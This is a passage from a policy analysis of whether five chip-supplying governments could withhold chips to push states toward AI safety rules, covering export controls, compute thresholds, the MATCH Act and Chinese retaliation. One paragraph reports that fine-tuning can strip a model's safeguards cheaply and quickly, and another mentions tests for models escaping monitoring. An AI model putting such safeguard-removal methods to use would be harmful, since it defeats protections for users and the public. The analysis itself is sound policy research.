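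Limits on chips work best for restricting how many copies of a model can run at once, because every running copy needs processors. Better algorithms let everyone run more copies per chip, so a country with ten times as many chips can still run roughly ten times as many AI agents. That advantage matters for dangers that grow with the number of agents, such as automated weapons research or surveillance of a whole population. It matters much less for dangers that need only one success, since a terrorist group designing a pathogen might need just a few copies of a sufficiently capable model.

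### How far Chinese models trail

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models varied widely in 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%.

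The testing company Artificial Analysis then made its index harder, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private questions. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the new version, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, or 28% lower. Kimi fell from fourth in the world on the old version to twelfth on the new one. Easy tests understate the differences between models because every model answers most questions correctly, so the larger gap is probably the better guide to how the models perform on difficult work.

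It is also the more relevant one for safety. In July, the British and American government institutes that test AI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which included a test of whether models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The older Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

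For a club, how long Chinese models lag behind American ones matters more than how many points they trail by. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match a closed American model, though not the best one. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Three to nine months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag for released models, though it could be longer in hacking.

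Comparing released models may understate the American lead. In November, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but nobody has published comparable scores for them.

### Capability that arrives without chips

The gap is so small partly because of distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer still needs chips for this training, but it avoids much of the research behind the stronger model. A chip ban does not block the answers, which travel over the internet.

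American companies have recently made distillation harder. The Business Times cites an unnamed source who said the companies' safeguards were part of the reason the Chinese company Z.AI had missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5. The new limits on rented chips could push the release into 2027. This thin evidence suggests that access to American models had been making up for some of the compute Chinese companies lacked. Anthropic and OpenAI can restrict that access without help from the Netherlands or Japan, and a club could restore it to a state that accepted the safety condition.

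Downloadable weights are harder to control because nobody can recall them. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual weights) and that anyone can download them. At one byte per parameter, they would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Those chips would cost about $1.1 million at 2025 prices. A government with no chip industry could therefore run a model it could never have trained, though it would need 35,000 H100s to run a thousand copies.

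*The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that removing a downloaded model's safeguards can take a few dozen training examples and a few minutes. In an earlier experiment, researchers broke the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model for less than $0.20 using the company's customisation service, so keeping a model's weights secret is not enough to protect its safeguards if customers can retrain it.

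Models of a given quality also get cheaper to run. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A chip ban on a country with no chip industry therefore cannot keep it below the level of the best downloadable model. The ban can still limit how many copies the country runs and make it wait for someone else to release a better model.

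If a safety condition covered training but not the release of weights, a compliant developer could still legally publish a model that spread to everyone outside the club.

### What this means for a compute threshold

Many AI laws use training compute to decide which models need extra precautions. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a model above 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, that change would offset only about 15 months of improvement.

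To keep covering the same capability, a threshold would have to halve about every four and a half months. Just before each revision, it would be six times too high if regulators revised it once a year, and about 2.4 times too high if they revised it every six months. Regulators could start with a lower threshold to leave a margin, but then they would have to supervise more harmless models.

Lowering the training-compute threshold could work for a few years at most. A threshold that started at 10²⁶ operations at the end of 2026 would fall to 10²⁴ by the middle of 2029. At that level, 100 H100s, worth about $3 million at 2025 prices, could train a model large enough to be covered in four months. Inspectors would then have to watch universities and small companies as well as a handful of large developers.

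The count would also need to cover more than the final training run. A distilled model benefits from compute that someone else used, so Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation. Regulators also can't judge a model by its first stage of training alone. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that GPT-4.5 did better than OpenAI's o3 at that stage but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3, which had more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

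Kaplan proposes testing finished models directly for general capability and the ability to escape monitoring, and tracking how much of a company's AI research is done by AI. These tests would not need a new threshold every few months, although testers would have to keep making them harder. Testers would also need access to models before release, whereas a government can count chips from outside the company. A safety condition could therefore use compute to decide whom to inspect, with one limit for single runs and another for a developer's total research compute. It could then use test results to decide what precautions the developer must take.

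If a chip club revises its threshold often, an outsider that accepts 10²⁶ does not know how much it will have to give up when the threshold falls to 10²⁴, so it may expect a higher cost of compliance, c, from the start. It might also suspect the five members of using revisions to hold back its industry. The members could reduce that suspicion by agreeing on a formula in advance, such as lowering the threshold every six months in line with measured efficiency gains, and by applying each revision to their own developers on the same day.

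## Whether the five would act together

A chip ban pressures an outsider only while the governments behind it maintain it. In the joining condition, q is the probability that they maintain it after the outsider refuses the safety condition, and q is 0.8 in the examples so far. No group of states has yet withheld chips over AI safety, so a better estimate has to come from bans with military aims and from how the five are behaving now.

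### COCOM and the power to veto a sale

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). It was based on an informal agreement, not a treaty, and had a small office in Paris. By the end, its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They drew up common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and dual-use technology, and each country enforced the lists under its own law.

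A government that wanted to let a company sell one of the more sensitive items had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could veto it. Without the veto, a government could have licensed a profitable sale and left its allies to share the military risk. But the governments also had to agree unanimously to add an item to the lists. The US traded little with the Soviet bloc and usually wanted longer lists than the Western Europeans, who traded more.

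A chip club with the same veto would have a higher q but a lower r, because one suspicious member could block sales the club had promised to a state that complied.

COCOM's record on China is less encouraging than its record on the Soviet Union. In 1952, during the Korean War, the members agreed on a stricter list of export restrictions for China. Britain, which wanted the trade, announced in 1957 that it would no longer apply the extra restrictions, and most of the others soon followed. The US kept its own embargo until 1971. The allies kept a basic ban for four decades, but the stricter one ended after five years, once a large trading country left it.

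The best-known breach came in the early 1980s, when Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers, and Norway's Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled them. The export papers described a simpler machine. A former employee of a trading company that had handled the sale told COCOM in 1985, but Japanese officials accepted Toshiba Machine's denial, and the case became public only in 1987. Congress then banned imports from the offending firms for three years, and Japan raised its penalties and hired more inspectors.

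The case shows how easily a ban can fail when each country polices its own exporters, since Japan did not want to find a violation by one of its own companies. It also shows that American pressure can improve an ally's enforcement. But that pressure followed a clear breach of rules Japan had accepted, which made it much easier for Japan to give way.

COCOM closed in 1994 because its members no longer agreed on an enemy. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has common control lists, but members cannot veto each other's sales. Russia belongs to it and can block additions to the lists, while Taiwan is not a member. That is partly why the US has negotiated its chip controls directly with a few governments.

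### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

After restricting its own exports in October 2022, the US asked Japan and the Netherlands to follow, and the three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. The Netherlands did the same for ASML's newer immersion DUV machines in September. It had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019.

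The US had to act alone for most of a year before its allies joined, while its own toolmakers lost sales. Chinese chipmakers used the time to buy equipment. China accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024, though this was partly because ASML was filling older orders and other customers were buying less.

Dutch governments have tended to object to American export controls first and adopt them later, so their protests are a poor guide to what they will eventually do. In October 2023, the United States claimed authority over exports of two older models of immersion lithography machine to advanced Chinese factories, and a year later the Dutch government took over the licensing of both. Stan (2026) notes in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* that the Netherlands criticised the American restrictions in 2023, introduced its own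 that year and has tightened them several times since.

The biggest remaining difference is over servicing. American companies such as Applied Materials are not allowed to maintain their machines in China's advanced factories. ASML and Tokyo Electron still are, even where they could no longer sell the same machine, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Both companies keep full-time staff at the factories to calibrate machines and swap parts.

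### What each government has at stake

The four allies differ in how much Chinese business they could lose and how much they rely on American protection.

| Government | Main business in China | Security tie to the US | Export law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | About 20% of ASML's 2026 revenue | NATO | EU dual-use regulation, plus a national rule on chipmaking machines |
| Japan | About two-fifths of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2025 | Defence treaty and over 50,000 US troops | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act |
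| South Korea | Samsung and SK hynix memory factories | Defence treaty and about 28,500 US troops | Foreign Trade Act |
| Taiwan | About a tenth of TSMC's revenue | No treaty, but a US law provides for arms sales | Foreign Trade Act and a list of strategic goods |

**The Netherlands** has the most concentrated stake because one company, ASML, would bear almost all of the loss. Tighter American rules could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which cites the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. This is a worst case in which ASML loses most of its sales in China, which were about €9.5 billion in 2025. ASML expects China's share of its revenue to fall from 29.1% in 2025 to about 20% in 2026. If the share keeps falling, a ban would cost the Netherlands less each year.

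**Japan** depends on China at least as heavily but has more to fear from China's military. Relations worsened sharply in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names Nikon and Canon alongside ASML as main targets of the new American bill, yet most of the public opposition has come from Europe. Of the two machine suppliers, Japan is probably the more reliable supporter of a ban on China, but its toolmakers would be reluctant to stop servicing machines if ASML kept doing so.

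**South Korea's** chipmakers could lose factories in China as well as sales to it. By common estimates, Samsung makes a third or more of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes a similar share of its DRAM in Wuxi. These factories need American tools. The US government gave both companies open-ended permission to import the tools in 2023, withdrew it in August 2025, and then issued annual licences for 2026. It can therefore pressure both companies every year by threatening not to renew.

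The ban on selling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China rests mainly on American law. When the US extended its foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan. South Korea has had to accept restrictions it did not write, so its companies' compliance is weak evidence of whether the country would choose to join a ban.

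**Taiwan** relies on the US more than any of the others do and has the least to gain from defying it. Like the US, it restricts sales to Huawei, but TSMC processors ended up in Huawei's AI chips because a customer ordered them without revealing where they would go. Taiwan's weakness as a member is its unsettled legal status. It can follow a club's rules but may be unable to sign its treaty or vote on its decisions.

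### Pax Silica has no safety rules

The five belong to one arrangement on AI and chips, though Taiwan only partly. The US launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a short declaration on securing supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and AI models. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom signed early, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. Taiwan endorsed the declaration in a joint statement with the US in January but did not sign it.

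The Netherlands signed in Washington on 23 June 2026, and the EU joined the same month. The Government of the Netherlands (2026) listed its reasons as economic security, more financing for AI, high-tech jobs and a stronger trading position, and did not mention making AI safer.

The declaration's signatories make non-binding commitments to invest together, reduce risky dependencies and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration does not require them to regulate frontier AI, test models or withhold chips from a state that fails to do so.

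Pax Silica could still save a club some work, because its members already meet to discuss chips and have agreed in principle to keep some technology from outsiders. But its membership creates a problem for a safety condition, because the Emirates is a partner and also one of the countries a club would most need to persuade to regulate. The US would therefore have to threaten a country it had just invited to join.

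Joining the pact did not settle the Dutch dispute with Washington over ASML either. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the declaration in the same week that he lobbied Washington against a bill to restrict ASML.

### The MATCH Act

That bill is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

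The process would run as follows under the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026):

1. Within 60 days, officials list the equipment that China and other countries of concern cannot make well in large volumes, along with the factories that make advanced chips there.
2. Diplomats meanwhile ask each allied supplier to refuse sales of this equipment, and to stop supplying or servicing the listed factories.
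3. By day 150, officials either certify that every ally has done so or name those that have not.
4. The US then applies its own controls to equipment from the countries named.

Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply. If President Trump signed the bill at the end of December 2026, allies would have until the end of May 2027, or late August with the extension. The US could lift its controls on an ally that complied, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its own controls. The act would expire after five years.

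A foreign machine would fall under the act if it contained any controlled American content, or a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Officials could also block the essential American components rather than the finished machine. The equipment covered includes every immersion DUV machine and the tools that etch and fill the vertical connections in HBM. The servicing covered includes remote help, training and software updates.

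The bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China as long as they remain foreign-owned. This protects Samsung and SK hynix, and probably makes South Korea less likely to join the Dutch campaign against the bill.

Supporters see the bill as a matter of fairness as well as security. American toolmakers gave up their Chinese servicing business expecting the allies to do the same, and the allies have not. ChinaTalk adds that years of negotiation had achieved little on this point. Supporters can also reasonably answer Dutch complaints about sovereignty by saying that the bill gives the Netherlands a chance to write the controls itself.

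The effect of a servicing ban is uncertain. Some experts told ChinaTalk that China's most advanced tools could be inoperable within a year. ChinaTalk doubts this, because ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire Chinese engineers for this work, and Chinese factories could employ them directly at higher pay. A member that gives up its servicing income therefore cannot be sure of gaining much security.

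#### The Dutch refusal

The Dutch government fought the bill for months and took a harder position in November. It called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament, "We will not simply be told what to do." He said he would ask the US administration not to enforce the bill if it passed.

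On 2 December, Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron, appearing with him in Paris, said that Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure. France also has its own reason to object, because the bill would hurt its chip industry, according to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML*. Germany and other EU states had already backed the Dutch.

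The Dutch parliament then wrote to American lawmakers, warning that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)). Jetten announced his own appeal to Congress by 5 December and plans to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami.

The dispute is over older machines, servicing and who decides, not over keeping advanced machines from China. Jetten argues that existing agreements already deal with the security concerns, and European officials say that harsher controls would speed up China's own toolmaking. This leaves some room for compromise, but it also suggests that the Netherlands has gone about as far as it wants to.

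Beijing has an obvious interest in the dispute. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) presents it as proof of American overreach. It highlights Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen's remark, made in Beijing on 25 November, that his country must make its own decisions on export controls.

#### The defence bill

Despite the objections, the act will probably pass. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include it along with two other chip bills, and Faisal reports that his was the last approval needed. Congress is due to vote in mid-December. Dagblad010 puts the chance of the act's defeat at almost nil as long as it remains part of the defence bill.

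The negotiators have made one concession, under which ASML and other companies could service restricted tools in China with American permission instead of being banned outright. This gives the Netherlands something to bargain for, but it also lets whoever runs the licensing office decide how strict the restrictions are.

Putting the controls on machines into law would raise q in the joining condition, because a president could no longer drop them to get a trade deal. It would also lower r, because a president could not offer China machines in exchange for AI safety rules. ChinaTalk presents this limit as an advantage, because American negotiators could tell Beijing that Congress had left them unable to make that offer.

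### Washington's reversals on Nvidia chips

While Congress was pressing the Netherlands to give up more sales, the US government was changing its mind about American ones.

| Date | US decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules | Tighter |
| July and August 2025 | Allows H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
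| December 2025 | Announces sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% share | Looser |
| January 2026 | Sets conditions for licensed sales of the H200 | Looser than before December |
| November 2026 | Restricts chips for overseas data centres that rent to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The revenue shares work like an export tax. They give Washington more reason to allow sales but don't limit what Chinese developers can build.

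Congress has been inconsistent too. In 2025 it considered the Gain AI Act, which would also have restricted chip sales, but dropped it from the defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. A year later, lawmakers are about to ban sales of the newer Blackwell chips while allowing H200 sales case by case. Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 to China, but it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its latest quarter, according to Faisal.

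The administration approved very large sales to Chinese companies, according to documents that Nash (2026) describes in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*. The tighter rule of November 2026 gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, as Wang (2026) reports in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*.

For a club, these reversals matter more than the Dutch protests, because a change of policy in Washington can end the ban on American-designed chips whatever the other four do. They also weaken the American case to allies, since the Dutch government would struggle to explain to voters why ASML should stop repairing old machines while Nvidia sells new chips to the same country and the US Treasury takes a share.

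Washington restricted H20 chip sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. A policy of keeping China dependent by selling it some chips but no chipmaking machines cannot explain that reversal, though the policy is coherent and the administration has defended chip sales in similar terms.

### Can compulsion replace agreement?

If its allies refuse, the US can try to force their companies to comply. It tried this in 1982, when President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. European governments, angry that the US claimed authority over firms on their soil, ordered the companies to carry on, and Reagan gave up within months.

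ChinaTalk thinks the MATCH Act would go better than the pipeline dispute did. The US has negotiated over chip machines for years, so the demand is no surprise. Western Europe saw the pipeline as vital to its energy supply, whereas a servicing ban mainly threatens the profits of a few companies. The Netherlands and Japan have also quietly let the US use its foreign direct product rule against smuggling through other countries. These are good points, but the Dutch reaction since November has been stronger than they suggest.

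A later dispute also supports ChinaTalk's view. In 2018 the US restored its sanctions on Iran, and the EU used a 1996 law, the Blocking Statute, to forbid European companies to comply. Most large companies left Iran anyway rather than lose the American market. ASML is even more exposed to American pressure, since its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego for ASML's machines. If Washington and The Hague gave ASML opposite orders, it would probably obey Washington.

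The EU could add the Blocking Statute to its response to the MATCH Act. It could also use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, which allows tariffs and limits on public contracts against a country that tries to force a policy on a member state. Using it would require a qualified majority of EU governments. Macron's wording fits that law's purpose, but he did not mention the US, and no government has committed to using it.

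The US also has limited power to compel cooperation. In theory it could cut ASML off from American technology, but ASML would then be unable to build machines for TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which make chips for American companies. That would hurt the US so badly that the threat is hard to believe. Fines are a more credible threat. ChinaTalk expects the administration to do no more than the minimum to enforce the act, and Sjoerdsma plans to ask for the same.

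The US also cannot compel everything that a club requires. It can stop ASML from shipping a machine, but it cannot make the Dutch government license one for a state that has complied. It cannot force allies to share intelligence about smuggling or send inspectors to data centres either.

Let p be the probability that the allies keep up a ban by choice, and k the probability that American pressure keeps it going if they do not. Then

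q = p + (1 − p)k

k should fall faster over time than p. Suppose, as a guess, that a ban held together by pressure has an 80% chance of surviving each year, and one held together by agreement has a 95% chance. After five years, the first would have a 33% chance of still being in place, and the second a 77% chance.

Allies could eventually escape the pressure by removing American parts from their machines. This would take many years, probably more than the five the MATCH Act would last, because the act would cover even machines containing chips designed with American software. But Europe has started to think about it. The Paris meeting where Jetten and Macron spoke was about reducing Europe's technological dependence, and ASML helped found the coalition behind it.

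The US might therefore be able to compel the others to cooperate for two to five years, roughly the period in which China will find foreign chips and machines hardest to replace. But a club might have to operate for decades, and using compulsion now could reduce the goodwill the US would need to found one.

### An estimate of q

Whether the five would act together depends on what they withhold. The figures below are rough judgements of how likely each ban on China is to last the next five years.

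| What China cannot get | What the ban depends on | q |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Dutch policy, unchanged since 2019 | 0.95 |
| New advanced immersion DUV machines | Dutch and Japanese policy, with US pressure behind it | 0.85 |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korean companies' obedience to US law | 0.8 |
| The newest AI chips | US policy | 0.7 |
| Servicing of machines already in China | Mostly US pressure | 0.5 |
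| AI chips a generation behind | US policy | 0.4 |

The servicing figure comes from the formula. If the allies have a 30% chance of choosing to stop and keeping it up for five years, and pressure otherwise has a 33% chance of lasting that long, q is about 0.53. The figure for older chips is low because of Washington's record since April 2025.

For chips as a whole, a q of 0.6 to 0.7 seems more realistic than 0.8. If China meets a fifth of its demand at home and can still smuggle and rent chips, it would accept a loss of up to 30 to comply when q is 0.8, but only up to 22 when q is 0.6. Doubts about Washington's resolve therefore reduce the club's leverage by about half as much as stopping all renting would increase it.

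These numbers depend on the five still seeing China as a military rival, which makes them more likely to keep up a ban whatever they think about AI safety. A ban on a friendly country would be less likely to last. If the Emirates refused to regulate their data centres, a ban would lose Nvidia a very large customer and Washington a partner in Pax Silica, with no military threat to justify the loss. For such a country q might be well under 0.5, which would cancel much of the advantage the five get from its lack of a chip industry.

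## What China could do in return

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate against his tariff, and later models allow retaliation only through trade taxes. China went further in October 2025, when it threatened to withhold minerals that manufacturers in all five countries need. The United States suspended a new export control a few weeks later. China's ability to make such threats makes it harder to assume a high q, the chance that the five countries keep up a ban.

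### Minerals, magnets and cheap chips

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals that are hard to separate. China mines about 60% of the world's rare earths used in permanent magnets, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). It also refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths. The other shares in the table are common industry estimates, and the times are approximate.

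| What China could withhold | China's share | Use in chipmaking | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths for magnets | 60% of mining, over 90% of refining | Motors that position wafers | Ten years or more for a mine, three to five for a refinery |
| Yttrium, another rare earth | Nearly all refining | Coatings that protect the inside of etching machines | Several years |
| Gallium | About 98% | Power chips, radio chips and lasers | One to three years, at existing alumina plants |
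| Germanium | About 60% | Optical fibre and some fast transistors | A few years, at existing zinc smelters |
| Older-generation chips | About a third of capacity | Power supplies and controllers in machines and servers | Two to three years for a factory, plus testing |

An AI processor contains very little of any of these minerals, so a Chinese ban would not immediately stop TSMC's production. It would first hurt the companies that build and repair chipmaking machines. The quantities are also small enough to stockpile or smuggle, so Chinese bans can be evaded too. After China banned sales of antimony to the US in December 2024, American imports of the metal from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply.

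But a factory that lacks a few kilograms of a coating material may have to stop a machine worth millions. *FT* (Наумова, 2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, puts the price of yttrium at $9 a kilogram in China and at least $1,150 elsewhere. Buyers who pay over 120 times the Chinese price evidently have no good substitute. China loses little revenue by refusing to sell, because it earns less from all its exports of rare earths and magnets than ASML earns from Chinese customers.

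### The controls of October 2025

China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, during a tariff war with the US. In May the US restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in July, after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports to American firms.

The next round was bigger and began on 29 September, when the US extended its Entity List to firms at least half owned by listed companies. Ten days later China announced controls on five more rare earths and on some processing technology and battery materials. As Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains, these controls were the first to cover goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. A foreign seller could have needed a Chinese licence if those rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of a product's value, and officials would have reviewed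 uses in advanced chips case by case. ASML might have needed Beijing's permission to ship a machine to TSMC, much as TSMC needs Washington's permission under the foreign direct product rule.

President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. He and Xi then met in South Korea on 30 October, and both governments suspended their newest measures for a year.

| | Suspended | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| China | The October controls; its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US; a 24% tariff; port fees | Licences for the seven rare earths; a ban on dual-use sales to the US military; a 10% tariff |
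| United States | The Entity List extension; port fees on Chinese ships; part of its tariffs | The main controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines |

The year ran out in November 2026, but neither government let its measures take effect. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November China extended the pause on the October controls to 10 January 2027, while the two sides negotiated a longer trade deal. The US postponed its Entity List extension to the same date. China later suspended the gallium and germanium ban until 27 January, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Congress is due to vote on the MATCH Act in mid-December, so Beijing could respond within weeks simply by letting these suspensions lapse.

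Twice in 2025, the US dropped a new chip restriction about six weeks after imposing it, while China was withholding minerals or threatening to. The minerals may not be the only reason, because the two countries were also bargaining over tariffs and farm exports. China's pressure did not get the US to lift the controls it has built up since 2022. China also hasn't retaliated against every new restriction. It extended the suspension of its gallium restrictions about a week after the US restricted rented chips. Withholding minerals seems to help China more in resisting tighter controls than in removing existing ones.

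### Nexperia

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes very simple chips, such as the transistors and diodes that carmakers use by the hundred. The Chinese firm Wingtech bought it in 2019, and the US put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. The September 2025 extension would have applied the same restrictions to Nexperia.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself a veto over Nexperia's decisions. It said it feared that the company's owner was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and placed nearly all of Nexperia's shares under independent control. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to win an exemption from US restrictions.

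China responded on 4 October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. About 70% of the company's shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe and cut and packaged them in China, so neither operation could quickly do the other's work. Within weeks, carmakers warned of stoppages, and Honda cut production in North America.

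After the Trump–Xi summit, China allowed exports for civilian use, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order. Each government gave up the measure that was hurting the other, but the court's measures stayed in force and Wingtech did not regain control of its company.

Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese halves have since become more separate. The Dutch side stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and the Chinese side found other suppliers. In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech and others for $2 billion over what it calls a competing supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). The same month the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to drop some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no force in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional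 ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). The court-appointed officials are now looking for investors. They deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

This went badly for everyone involved. Wingtech's shares lost more than 70% of their value in 2026, and the Dutch government learned how quickly China could hurt European industry with parts that cost a few cents.

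### Controls on Chinese AI

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as part of a wider revision that also covers solar power and biotechnology. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) describes the main categories. China would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. It could restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities, along with some designs for AI processors and memory chips. The revised list would also ban exports of AI that writes and mutates malicious code, according to *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

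The exemptions are large. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would not apply to anything already released as open source or published in academic papers. New open-source exports, and Chinese companies that run their own data centres abroad, would get simpler licensing. The public consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement.

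This would be weak retaliation against the five, because American companies have better models, but it could hurt countries that rely on free Chinese models. Kimi K3 is exempt because it is already public, but successors of its size could need a licence.

The draft may even help a safety club, because a Chinese licensing office could stop developers from publishing a model's weights, which a chip ban cannot do. The commerce ministry's stated aims include preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control, but the office could just as easily withhold models for commercial or political reasons.

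### Picking off one member

China might be able to break a ban by concentrating its retaliation on one of the five countries. Suppose the five value a ban at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 3 after subtracting lost sales, and China can do 10 units of harm in total (the numbers are invented). If China spreads the harm evenly, each country loses 2 and all five still prefer the ban. If it directs all the harm at the last country, that country is 7 worse off with the ban than without it and has good reason to leave. One departure may be enough to break the ban if companies in several countries make the same machine.

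China has put such pressure on Japan since November 2025, though over Prime Minister Takaichi's remark about Taiwan rather than chips. In January 2026 it tightened its checks on dual-use exports to Japan. Shipments of some forms of tungsten, which toolmakers and chipmakers need, fell to zero that month and were still at zero in June. Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials, used in strong magnets, fell 82% in the first half of the year, and its yttrium imports fell 74%, according to Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026).

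China's pressure on Japan was selective. China kept exporting light rare earths to Japan and resumed gallium exports in May after a four-month pause (Nurmamat, 2026, *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*). According to the Straits Times article, China chose curbs harsh enough to hurt Japan but too mild to provoke the US. During those months, the truce protected American buyers. By October, Japan had only a few months' stock of yttrium left and was asking the US to intercede with China. The pressure has failed so far, since Takaichi has not retracted the remark. But the head of Sumitomo Electric, a large tungsten buyer, has called for talks with China if the curbs continue.

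Beijing has treated the Dutch more gently. It has publicly condemned the MATCH Act but made no specific threat. In July its embassy in Washington said that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served no one's interest (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). When the Dutch foreign minister visited Beijing in November, the two governments issued a joint declaration on continuing their consultations over export controls (Chen, 2026, *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense*). This restraint is sensible, since threats might push the Dutch back towards Washington while they are resisting the bill.

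### What members could do for each other

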